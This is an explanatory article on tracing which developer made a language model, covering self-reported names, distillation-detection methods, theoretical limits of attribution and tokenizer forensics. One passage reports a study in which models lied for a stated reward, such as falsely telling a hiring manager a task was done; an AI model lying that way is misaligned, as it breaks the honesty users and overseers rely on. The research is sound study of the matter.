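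The same explanation works for Claude. Chinese web text contains many assistants introducing themselves as DeepSeek or Qwen, and Anthropic may have trained Claude on its own name mostly in English. *Data Explorer*, from ZenMux, a seller of model access, shows how often models name themselves correctly in ten languages. Claude Opus 4.8 does worst in Chinese, at 67%, which fits this explanation. Simplified Chinese has the highest overall rate of the ten languages, at 91%, so Chinese doesn't confuse models in general. Tencent's hy3-preview gets its name right 98% of the time in Simplified Chinese and 1% of the time in French.

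A customer who sees "I am Qwen" may actually be talking to Qwen. A reseller could charge for Claude but pass the messages to a cheaper model with a hidden instruction to call itself Claude, and that instruction may work less well in Chinese. APIYI, which sells access to models, insists that a wrong name does not mean the model is fake. The academic support it cites is the 26% figure from the 2024 survey, which did not test whether resellers deliver what they advertise. Bruckner could not distinguish one company's flagship service from an open-weight Qwen model, so substitution is a real possibility.

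The name a model gives cannot settle whether a reseller has substituted another model. The examiner can put the same Chinese questions to Anthropic's own service. If the wrong names appear there at a similar rate, substitution isn't needed to explain them. If they don't, the next step would be to compare token counts and one-word answers between the two services. These comparisons are better than asking the model again, but they would not catch a reseller who substitutes another model for only some requests.

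### What changes along with the name

All of these surveys recorded only the name a model gave. In July 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for work on AI safety, tested whether anything else changes with the name. They used three Chinese models (Zhipu's GLM 5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B) and four Western ones (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). A one-line system prompt told each model who it was, for example "You are Claude". The researchers then examined the name the model gave, its answers on six subjects that are politically sensitive in China, its willingness to lie for a stated reward, and a wider range of behaviour, which they tested in full only on GLM. A model that had learned Claude as a distinct character should start behaving like Claude when told to be Claude, while one that had learned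 only the name should behave as before.

Most models accepted the name the prompt gave them. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a false identity, the model accepted that identity in at least nine out of ten answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself Kimi in all ten answers.

Kimi K3's results were unusual. With no system prompt, it called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers, yet when told that it was Claude, it agreed only 5 times out of 10. With only ten answers, the true rate of unprompted claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi quotes a user who put the rate at one in ten. Ryan Greenblatt ran controlled probes of the same model and found that most of its claims to be Claude came from a single phrasing, which could easily explain the difference. Three days after the first run, the MATS researchers tried again and got no claims to be Claude in 40 answers,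 so an examiner who had not saved the earlier answers would have had no evidence of the claims. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

The main behavioural results for GLM and Kimi were these:

| | GLM 5.2, no identity given | GLM 5.2, told it is Claude | Kimi K3, no identity given | Kimi K3, told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese subjects | 17% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
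| Lies when offered a reward | 63–69% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Opens with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |

With the controls taken into account, GLM's results look much less like a second character emerging. GLM gave uncensored answers 62 to 81% of the time when told that a Western laboratory had developed it, and 27% of the time when told that a Beijing laboratory had, so the developer's supposed location explains most of the change. A system prompt containing only the date cut GLM's overall rate of lying to 43%, and every assistant identity the researchers tried brought it to between 20 and 40%. In one of the lying scenarios, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document and will hire only candidates who say yes. Claude's name had no detectable effect on lying beyond that of the other assistant identities.

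GLM's phrasing is better evidence of something specific to Claude. Sonnet 4.6 used that opening in 88% of its answers in these scenarios, and GPT-5.2 never used it. But GLM exaggerated when answering as Claude, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for Sonnet.

Kimi K3 barely changed on any measure. Its honesty matched GPT-5.2's as well as Claude's. The censorship figures show little about its weights, because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of 48 requests before they reached the model.

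The researchers say that the wrong names do not prove distillation, but they think the names show that Claude's self-concept is embedded in the weights. That seems about right. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Such copying might produce a model that calls itself Claude, but so might ordinary web text. A model that calls itself Claude can also behave quite differently from Claude. The Qwen model that learned to call itself Claude from those 1,000 answers still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, whereas its Claude teacher called the island's status contested.

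### What a wrong name is worth

Suppose a model of unknown origin says Company A made it. If it says this in one answer out of a hundred, accident is an adequate explanation, given the survey results. Accident is much less likely if the model says it nearly every time, in every language and under every phrasing, since even the worst model in the March sweep named the wrong maker only 77% of the time. Consistency therefore helps an examiner rule out contamination, but it can't show whether the model came from Company A or a careful forger. An occasional answer naming Company A shouldn't be treated as more genuine than a consistent one, because a forger could train a model to give that answer only occasionally.

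A model may name the wrong maker because of its system prompt or its training. If the name disappears when the examiner removes the system prompt, whoever runs the service probably put it there, and it did not come from the weights. To remove the prompt, an examiner usually needs the weights or a host that adds no instructions of its own. The March sweep had to exclude 25 models because every available provider added hidden instructions. If the name remains without the prompt, as Nex's did in the Rio model, it at least came from training.

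A long, specific description of the model is better evidence than a name, provided that the description is private. When Greenblatt wrote the start of Kimi K3's answer, the model produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", a label programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. Anthropic publishes those labels, and they appear in a great deal of computer code, so knowing them doesn't require inside knowledge. The real Claude models do not describe themselves that way, so Kimi probably learned the label from text about Claude or records of its use, rather than from Claude's answers about itself. GLM's excess of "I appreciate" may similarly reproduce Claude's reputation. An examiner who suspects a false flag could look for such exaggerations, although contamination produces them too.

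If an unsigned model recited word for word a description that Company A never published, that would practically rule out contamination from the open web. The source could still be anyone who had Company A's weights, or who had extracted the description from its model and trained on it. But if the unsigned model was reciting the text before Company A let outsiders use its own model, the source was almost certainly someone inside Company A or someone who had stolen from it.

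## Experiments on outputs: does a distilled model pass for its teacher?

A developer can train a model to say that almost any developer made it. Prose style is harder to control because it shows in everything the model writes. Several research groups have therefore built programs that identify a model by its prose, and have tested them on both original models and distilled students. If a student's prose passes for its teacher's, an examiner who relies on prose will name the wrong developer.

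### Recognising a family by its prose

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a program that assigns a text to one of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. Ko and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model. They kept its weights fixed, added a small set of adjustable weights for each family, and trained each set to predict the next token in about 30,000 texts by that family. This produced five slightly different language models, each tuned to one family's prose. All five families had generated their texts, which included news articles and product reviews, from the same prompts, so the choice of subject could not reveal the family.

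To attribute a new text, ATLAS computes how probable each token is under each of the five models. The simplest rule would multiply each model's probabilities together and pick the family with the highest product, but then one strange token could decide the result. Suppose Claude wrote the text, and 13 of its tokens are twice as probable under the Claude model as under the GPT model. A single token that is 10,000 times more probable under the GPT model, perhaps part of an odd surname, would outweigh all 13.

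ATLAS avoids this by clipping. At token $t$, the score of family $k$ is

$$r_{k,t} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\ 1\right)$$

where $p_k(y_t)$ is the probability that family $k$'s model gives to the token, considering the text before it. If three families' models give a token probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the families score 1, 0.5 and 0.125. No family can score above 1 on a token, however far ahead it is, so two of the ordinary tokens in the example are enough to cancel the surname. ATLAS averages the scores over the whole text, and over several versions of the formula that soften the ratios, then picks the family with the highest average. In a smaller training run, clipping raised accuracy on newer model versions from 78.24% to 82.79%.

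With the full training set, accuracy was as follows:

| | Versions seen in training | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 99.72% | 84.30% |
| New topics | 97.97% | 74.27% |

Guessing would score 20%, and the best of nine rival methods scored 65.27% in the hardest condition. New topics alone hardly lower ATLAS's score, even though they came with differently worded instructions. New model versions lower it considerably, because a developer's prose changes from one release to the next. An unsigned model is usually a new release, so the right-hand column applies to it.

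The errors also lean toward Claude. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of texts from newer Gemini models to Claude on familiar topics and 52.5% on new ones. For newer GPT models, the figures were 13.7% and 24.2%. It correctly identified over 92% of Claude's own texts. So on a new topic, ATLAS is less than twice as likely to answer "Claude" when Claude wrote the text as when a newer Gemini model did. Collecting more texts would not help, because a majority vote would attribute the newer Gemini models' texts to Anthropic.

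### Students with known teachers

Ko and colleagues next ran a version of ATLAS with only three candidates, GPT, Claude and Gemini, on six public models whose makers had named the teacher they used. Each of the six models wrote about 2,000 texts. This version scored texts differently, without clipping. It measured how much better each family's model predicted a text than plain Qwen2.5-7B did, and used Mistral and Llama texts to set a baseline.

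| Student's base model | Teacher's family | Texts assigned to the teacher's family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini | 63.3% |

The teacher's family ranked first in all six cases. The two GPT students had different base models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, but both resembled GPT. Two other students started from the same Qwen3-8B weights, and each resembled its own teacher. Six cases is a small sample, however. If the true success rate were 70%, all six would still succeed about 12% of the time.

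These successes show how the scores could mislead an examiner trying to identify a model's developer. Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to find the students' teachers, but none of the six teachers' developers had made the students. If someone had published the Llama-based student without a name, the same scores would have pointed to OpenAI. The likelihood ratio between "OpenAI made this" and "someone distilled it from OpenAI's model" is therefore close to 1, although the scores can help rule out the possibility that the model has no connection to GPT.

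The students mostly scored well below the 99.72% that ATLAS achieved on familiar models. With 2,000 texts, the gap between 76% and 99% is far too large to be chance, but it may not help an examiner identify a distilled model, because genuine new releases also score low. In the five-family test, at most 67.5% of the texts from newer Gemini versions were attributed to Gemini, even on familiar topics. The two Gemini students scored 76.0% and 63.3%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different scores and different numbers of candidates, but it suggests that another developer's model, distilled from an old Gemini, can look about as much like Gemini as Google's own next release does.

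The table probably understates what a deliberate imitator could achieve, because the developers of these student models were not trying to deceive anyone. They named their teachers publicly and presumably cared more about skill than resemblance. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) treats deliberate fingerprint spoofing as a practical risk for customers, since a dishonest service could pass off a weak model as an expensive one.

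### Deployed models that resemble Claude or GPT

Ko and colleagues also applied the three-candidate version to commercial models whose developers have reported no such teacher. ATLAS identified Claude as the source of 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7, 85.2% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% of those by GLM 5.2. It identified GPT as the source of 90.6% of the texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These shares are as high as those of the confirmed students, but Ko and colleagues describe the results only as resemblance and do not claim that they confirm public accusations that Chinese companies distil American models.

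This caution is justified because the program had to divide every model's texts among three families, so even a model that learned its style from a fourth company would get a "closest" family. As a partial safeguard, ATLAS counts the texts that none of the three family models predicts better than plain Qwen2.5-7B. These made up at most 0.4% of each Chinese model's texts, compared with 68.2% for Falcon3-7B and 74.6% for Granite-3.0-8B, two models with no reported distillation from the three families.

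This is weaker evidence of distillation than it first appears, because Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are small models from 2024, while the Chinese models are large and recent, and recent models may simply write more like one another. The safeguard also rejected 30.2% of texts from the Llama-based model, a confirmed student of GPT. That is far more than it rejected from any of the commercial models, which have no known teacher, so the rejection rate cannot be a good measure of how much distillation took place.

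ATLAS tends to mistake newer models for Claude, which is another reason for doubt, although the baseline from Mistral and Llama may correct for some of this bias. The bias can't explain all the results, because ATLAS firmly attributed DeepSeek's model to GPT, and did the same with xAI's Grok-4.7, at 92.2%. All of these models may also have been affected by contamination or shared suppliers of training data.

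Differences between versions show that these scores would be poor evidence of who made a model. ATLAS found MiniMax-M2.7 overwhelmingly similar to Claude, but matched MiniMax-M3 to GPT, by 56.4% to 43.6%. An examiner who assumed the closest family came from the same developer would have attributed M2.7 to Anthropic and M3 to OpenAI. ATLAS also split DeepSeek-V3.2's texts among all three families, with no share above 42%, but matched the later V4-Pro to GPT.

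A model can also keep writing like another developer's model after it stops naming the wrong maker. Kimi K2.6 had largely stopped naming the wrong maker in Krishna and Jain's museum-label questions, but 85.2% of its texts still looked like Claude's. If Moonshot did retrain the model on its own name, the retraining did not remove this resemblance.

### Grammar as a fingerprint

Other groups start from a model they assume is a student and try to find its teacher. The obvious methods work poorly. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five candidate teachers. They tried matching each student to the teacher with the most similar wording, but the similarity scores were barely better than chance at telling right teachers from wrong ones. They also measured the probability each teacher assigned to the students' texts,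 expecting it to be high for the teacher's own student, but Gemma, for example, assigned especially low probabilities to its own student's summaries.

Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog slept" became article, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a simple classifier on the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts and tested it on the students' texts. According to their results table, it was 51% to 71% accurate across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing, though the paper's text gives slightly different figures for some datasets. On general instructions, word sequences did slightly better than grammatical patterns, at 56% to 55%. The classifier had to choose one of the five teachers, even if none of them had taught the model.

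*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a program called SCOUT, which does not have to name a teacher. SCOUT puts the same questions to the suspect and to every candidate teacher, and counts grammatical patterns of three to five words in the answers. Some of the distinctive patterns are easy to recognise: Llama-3.3 writes headings such as "Step 2", Qwen-3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, omits subjects and articles, as in "Need third". SCOUT discards the patterns that every candidate uses about equally and measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's average profile.

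Raw distances can mislead, because some candidates write in a middling style that is close to everybody's. SCOUT therefore compares the suspect's distance from a candidate with the distances of the other candidates from the same one:

$$Z = \frac{\text{suspect's average distance} - \text{other candidates' average distance}}{\text{spread of the other candidates' distances}}$$

A strongly negative $Z$ means the suspect is closer to the candidate than unrelated models usually are. SCOUT names the candidate with the lowest $Z$ only if that $Z$ is lower than the next lowest by a set margin.

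Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 19 small students trained on maths answers and another 19 trained on conversation. It identified the right teacher for 18 of the maths students and 15 of the conversation students. When they removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT named no teacher for any student. They also examined twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. SCOUT traced all twelve to R1 on both maths and conversation, although ten of them had been trained on no more R1 text since the original distillation. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues traced nine on maths and only one on conversation.

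A teacher's style can therefore survive a good deal of later training, including reinforcement learning. But Jang and colleagues report that further training on example answers can make an earlier source unrecoverable, and warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove that the developer used none. They also found that SCOUT identifies the exact teacher much less often when the list includes closely related models.

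SCOUT can reject every candidate, which improves on a forced choice and would protect an innocent company from many coincidental matches. It offers much less protection against framing. In a false flag of this kind, the impersonated company is on the list and its style really is in the model, so SCOUT would be right to report a strong match. The examiner would then be wrong to conclude that the company behind the teacher also developed the distilled model.

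### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use more information. They compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself, called the reference, and look at what changed. Their group includes a researcher at OpenAI, whose models feature in some of the results. For a text $y$ by a candidate teacher, the score is

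$$f(y) = L_{\text{reference}}(y) - L_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss per token, a measure of how surprising the model finds the text. A positive score means that the candidate's writing became less surprising between the two versions.

The subtraction can change which model looks like the teacher. Suppose the suspect has a loss of 0.6 on Llama's texts and 1.1 on R1's. The lower loss on Llama's texts could mean that Llama is the teacher, or only that its texts are easy for any model to predict. If the earlier version had losses of 0.7 and 1.5, the loss fell by only 0.1 on Llama's texts but by 0.4 on R1's, which points to R1.

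In experiments with 19 students and four possible teachers, Rawat and colleagues found the right teacher every time. Without the reference, the same kind of calculation failed for every student of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-3-8B. They also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven publicly released R1 students they tried. Accuracy dropped to 50% when the teacher had used elaborate custom instructions that the examiner didn't know about. It recovered to 75% when they showed the candidate teachers some of the student's own answers as examples to follow.

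Deciding whether a model was distilled at all is harder than picking its teacher from a list that contains it. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues required the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a fixed margin on two sets of questions. They detected 13 of the 19 students, including only one of the seven that had learned from Llama. When they removed the true teacher from the list, they named a wrong teacher in none of the 19 cases if they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher, and in 5 if they had not. Jang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, repeated this kind of test on their own maths student models and got 3 and 10 false accusations out of 19, respectively.

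The main results of the four designs are:

| Design | What the examiner needs | Right teacher named | Wrong teacher named after removing the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The suspect's text, and many texts from each candidate | 6 of 6 students | Not tested in this form |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | The suspect's text, and texts from each candidate | 51–71% accuracy with five candidates | Always, since it has to choose |
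| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version | 13 of 19 students | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 for an unfamiliar teacher |
| SCOUT | The suspect's and candidates' answers to the same questions | 18 of 19 (maths), 15 of 19 (conversation) | 0 of 19 in both |

The method of Rawat and colleagues is of little use on an unsigned model, because the examiner doesn't have an earlier version to compare it with. Anyone who could supply the right version would already know much about the model's origin. Using the wrong one can also make the method miss the teacher. When Jang and colleagues used a version from after the distillation as the reference, the method found R1 in only 3 of its 12 descendants.

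Rawat and colleagues had this problem with GPT-OSS. They had no suitable earlier version, so they used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The best matches were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. A careless examiner might have reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS on the outputs of Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues call the result highly uncertain and suggest that R1 and QwQ may instead carry traces of OpenAI's o1. They included o1 among the candidates, but OpenAI doesn't publish its original reasoning, so o1 may be a closer match than it appeared.

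This method depends heavily on reasoning text. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, they could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of its students. Many commercial developers hide their models' reasoning or show only summaries. If an unsigned model appears to have Company A's style, the best test may therefore need reasoning text that only Company A can provide.

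None of the four designs separates "this candidate wrote the text" from "a model that learned from this candidate wrote it". ATLAS classifies text by model family, and the other three assume that the suspect was distilled from another model. To catch a false flag, an examiner would need a test that compares genuine new releases by Company A with models that other developers distilled from Company A's, and none of these experiments made that comparison directly.

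### When text alone cannot settle the source

More text would help with random errors, but in some cases no amount is enough. In *Can Adversarial Attacks by Large Language Models be Attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) treat a model as the set of texts it can produce and ask whether an examiner who sees more and more of its output must eventually settle on the right model. The question goes back to a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold about learning languages from examples.

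Suppose one candidate model can write texts of any length, and infinitely many others each have their own length limit. If the longest text so far has 500 words, it could come from the unlimited model or from any model whose limit is at least 500. If the examiner always guesses the smallest limit that fits, and the unlimited model is the true source, each new longest text will force another guess and the examiner will never settle. If the examiner guesses the unlimited model and the source has a limit, no text will expose the mistake. A preprint with the same title, *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024), makes the general point that other languages in the class can match the true one on every finite sample and still differ from it later.

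Cebrian and colleagues distinguish four situations:

| Candidate models | Can text identify the source? |
|---|---|
| Infinitely many, deterministic | No |
| Infinitely many, probabilistic | No |
| Finitely many, deterministic | Yes |
| Finitely many, probabilistic | Not always |

Real language models are probabilistic and finite in number, so the last row is the closest to practice. Its answer, "not always", still allows examiners to succeed often, and ATLAS shows that real families on a short list are often easy to tell apart. The theorems don't give a failure rate, but they do show that an examiner can fail even with a short, complete list of candidates. In practice the list is neither short nor complete. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that the number of plausible source models doubles about every six months, or grows 64-fold in three years, even if they count only open models and allow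 each at most one round of extra training on one new dataset. If developers combine datasets, the number could double as often as every 0.28 years, which would mean growth of about 1,700-fold in three years.

A false flag makes this problem worse, because somebody has deliberately trained a student of Company A's model to resemble it. If the list of candidates leaves out that student, even a method that correctly identifies every model on the list will attribute the student's output to Company A.

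### What the student does not inherit

A student can acquire recognisable traces of its teacher without much of the teacher's ability. Rawat and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and could identify the teacher in every case. The students' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 67.25% to between 68.4% and 69.75%. On the harder MATH500, they rose from 32.6% to between 34% and 40.6%.

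Other students gained more, so ability does transfer to some extent. A Gemma model went from 38% to 53% on GSM8K, and a Qwen model with 3 billion weights went from 39.8% to 53.4% on MATH500. But Rawat and colleagues left out 5 of the 24 planned students because training had not improved them, which makes distillation look more effective than it was. A developer with millions of answers and a larger student could copy far more of the teacher's ability. The experiment supports the narrower claim that very little training leaves a detectable trace of the teacher, while ability takes more training and may hardly transfer at all.

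Rawat and colleagues saved the 1.5-billion-weight student after every 16 examples and could already name the teacher after 32. The first update had left the weights practically unchanged, so a single real adjustment was enough to leave a detectable trace. The student's prose might still not have passed for its teacher's at that point, because the method compares the student with its own earlier version and can pick up a shift far too small for a reader to notice, or perhaps for ATLAS to detect.

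A student also shows its teacher's style on subjects that the teacher's answers didn't cover. Rawat and colleagues could still trace students trained on maths answers when testing them with texts about computer code. Knowledge should not spread this way, because maths solutions contain no facts about subjects such as Peruvian tax law. The Qwen model that learned to call itself Claude but kept its old position on Taiwan fits this expectation, though it is a single case and involves an opinion rather than a rare fact.

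An examiner could try to use this difference by asking an unsigned model obscure questions that Company A's models reliably answer. None of these experiments tested rare knowledge, so the method has no measured error rate. If the model failed, that would be some evidence that Company A didn't make it, but Company A might also have made a small model that knows less than its flagship. Success would prove little if the answers were public, since any capable developer's model could have learned them. The most useful questions would concern facts found only in Company A's private training data, but Company A would have to help choose them, and it has a stake in the result.

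## Experiments on tokenizers: what a borrowed vocabulary proves

A developer fixes a model's vocabulary before training begins, but each later round of training can change the model's prose. The vocabulary's stability helped examiners use token counts to trace Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha to Zhipu. But many developers publish their tokenizers, which anyone can use to train a new model, so an examiner who finds a match needs to know what else could have produced it.

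### How merging builds a vocabulary

Nearly all recent language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. To build the tokenizer, the developer runs a program on a large sample of text. The program starts from single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, joins that pair into a new token and counts again. It normally splits the text into words first, so that no token runs across two words.

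Suppose the sample contains only "the" six times, "hen" four times and "then" three times. The pair "h" and "e" occurs in all thirteen words, so the program joins it first. The remaining steps follow from recounting:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 13 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 9 | the |
| 3 | he + n | 4 | hen |
| 4 | the + n | 3 | then |

This ordered record is the merge list, and the finished tokenizer applies the merges to new text in the same order. The order preserves information about the sample text. If the sample had come from a poultry newsletter, with "hen" nine times, "the" four times and "then" still three times, "hen" would have been the second merge and "the" the third. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that a merge list holds strictly more information than the vocabulary alone, so a developer who publishes only the vocabulary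 withholds some of the evidence.

### Inferring the text from the merges

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, ran this reasoning backwards. Each merge implies that the chosen pair was at least as common as every other pair at that step. With some invented numbers, suppose that every thousand pairs of English text include "t" followed by "h" 30 times and never include a semicolon followed by a line break. In computer code the figures are 5 and 20. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, and a fraction $\alpha$ of its text was code, then

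$$20\alpha \ge 30(1-\alpha) + 5\alpha$$

so at least two thirds of the text was code. Another merge might show in the same way that code made up at most 71%. Hayase and colleagues collect the inequalities from a long run of merges and find the mixture that violates them least.

Hayase and colleagues tested their method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures of text. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages. It was a little over one percentage point for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because the kinds share most of their vocabulary. The method also needs sample text similar to the tokenizer's training text. When the researchers used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from ten languages of general web text, the typical error rose from roughly 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points.

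"Data Mixture Inference" estimated that the text used to train the GPT-3.5 tokenizer was 63% code and that the text used to train GPT-4o's was 39% non-English. Outsiders can't check those figures directly. Meta had described the training mixture of its first Llama model, and there the paper inferred 23% books where Meta reported 4.5%. The paper's explanation is that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text from the model. If so, even a perfect reading of a tokenizer's merge list may reveal little about the model's training data.

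Later studies tested whether a particular dataset was in the text used to build a tokenizer. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) built some tokenizers with the dataset and some without it, then checked which group's unusual tokens the target shared. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a website that was in the text scored higher than one that wasn't 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 87.5% by concentrating on rare tokens. A rare string may enter the vocabulary only if a website repeats it often, whereas common strings get in whichever websites the developer uses. Merge order, which is very informative about the overall mixture of text, added almost nothing here.

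Jain and colleagues detected 36.8% of the websites in a tokenizer's training data at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent websites, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 37. But their benchmark had only 4,133 websites, and they knew how the target tokenizer was built. A commercial tokenizer is probably trained on far more text, which would reduce each site's influence.

In a study mainly about tokens that models have hardly seen, Land and Bartolo report fragments of Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary and phrases apparently from Chinese advertisements in GPT-4o's. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) finds such tokens in the vocabularies of several later OpenAI models too. These tokens are good evidence of where a vocabulary came from, but a few of them are weaker evidence about the text behind it as a whole, since Land and Bartolo traced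 several long tokens in the open-weight model StarCoder2 to one document each.

All of this evidence is about whoever built the tokenizer. If another developer copies Company A's entire tokenizer, even a perfect analysis of the merge list will describe only Company A's training text, not the copier's.

### Why unrelated models share a vocabulary

The simplest reason for a model to have another developer's tokenizer is that its own developer trained it from scratch with a published one. This saves work and keeps the model compatible with existing software. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use the GPT-2 tokenizer, and OLMo uses the one from GPT-NeoX. Meta's Llama 3 copies the first 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer in order and adds 27,744 of its own. Hayase and colleagues estimate that most of the added merges are for languages other than English. Two developers working independently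 would never produce the same 100,000 merges, so Meta certainly copied them, but it still made Llama 3 itself.

Alibaba's Qwen and Stability AI's StableLM2 also build on that OpenAI vocabulary, so an examiner may not be able to tell these families apart by comparing token counts on ordinary English. Numbers can help, because Qwen 2.5 splits "1234" into four tokens, while Llama 3 splits it into "123" and "4". A shared vocabulary could also lead two analysts to different developers, as happened with Ox Alpha, even if both counted correctly.

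A developer may instead convert a finished model to a different vocabulary, sometimes to make it more efficient in a particular language. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) openly describes replacing the 151,000-token vocabulary of three small Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token one designed for Portuguese. Conversion can also let a small model speed up a large one by drafting text for it to check, which works only if both use the same tokens.

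A developer who further trains somebody else's weights usually keeps the tokenizer, because the weights include a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. Nvidia, for example, trained some of its Nemotron models from Qwen's weights.

### What a conversion costs and leaves behind

To convert a model, the developer needs embeddings for tokens the model has never used. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) introduced a second neural network that predicts them for any tokenizer. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trained that network to reproduce the original model's behaviour, which raised one converted model's score on yes-or-no questions from 67.5 to 74.0. *Token Distillation* (2025) reports still better embeddings without the second network, but conversion is slower.

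Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, avoid training altogether. If a token exists in both vocabularies, they keep the model's own embedding for it. They approximate every other token as a weighted sum of a few shared ones. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, and on the school mathematics test GSM8K were as follows:

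| Conversion | MMLU, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo (12B) to Llama 3's vocabulary | 64.5%, 62.2% | 55.9%, 14.6% |
| Llama 3 (1B) to Qwen 2.5's vocabulary | 36.7%, 36.4% | 6.8%, 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) to Mistral NeMo's vocabulary | 72.0%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 78.0% |

Converted models lose little general knowledge, so an examiner can't expect one to be noticeably bad. Mathematical ability collapses in the top two rows, where the old and new vocabularies split numbers differently, and mostly survives in the bottom row, where both use single digits. The small Llama was already very poor at mathematics, so its decline is weaker evidence. Goddard and Neto also noticed that the models with mismatched number tokens often gave one-digit answers to problems that needed several digits, which is a useful clue because anyone with query access can look for it.

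Further training may erase this clue. After training on two billion more tokens of text, the converted Llama had regained most of its lost ability to predict ordinary text. Goddard and Neto say such training also helps with mathematics, but their table of results after training omits GSM8K, a mathematics test.

An examiner with the weights has better evidence, because this kind of conversion copies the embeddings of shared tokens exactly from the original model and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo share about 71,000 tokens, so in the first conversion above, the examiner could match the embedding rows for these tokens to those in the original Mistral NeMo. Independent training would not produce these matches. However, further training would change the rows somewhat, and the method works only if the examiner compares the model with the right parent.

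### Tokens the model has hardly seen

A developer who borrows a tokenizer and trains on different text will leave some tokens almost unused. People call these glitch tokens because a model may garble them or answer as if the user had typed something else. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) collected 7,895 examples from seven well-known models and three commercial ones.

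In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched model weights for undertrained tokens. In many models, training gradually shrinks the embedding of a token that never appears, so an embedding near zero is suspicious. They took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed undertrained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

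| Tokenizer from | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

Models that borrow a tokenizer but train on different text have more such tokens, as expected. Pythia, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, doesn't, apparently because both were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. So the count measures how much a model's training text differed from its tokenizer's, not who trained the model. Company A would also raise the count if it kept its old tokenizer but changed its training data.

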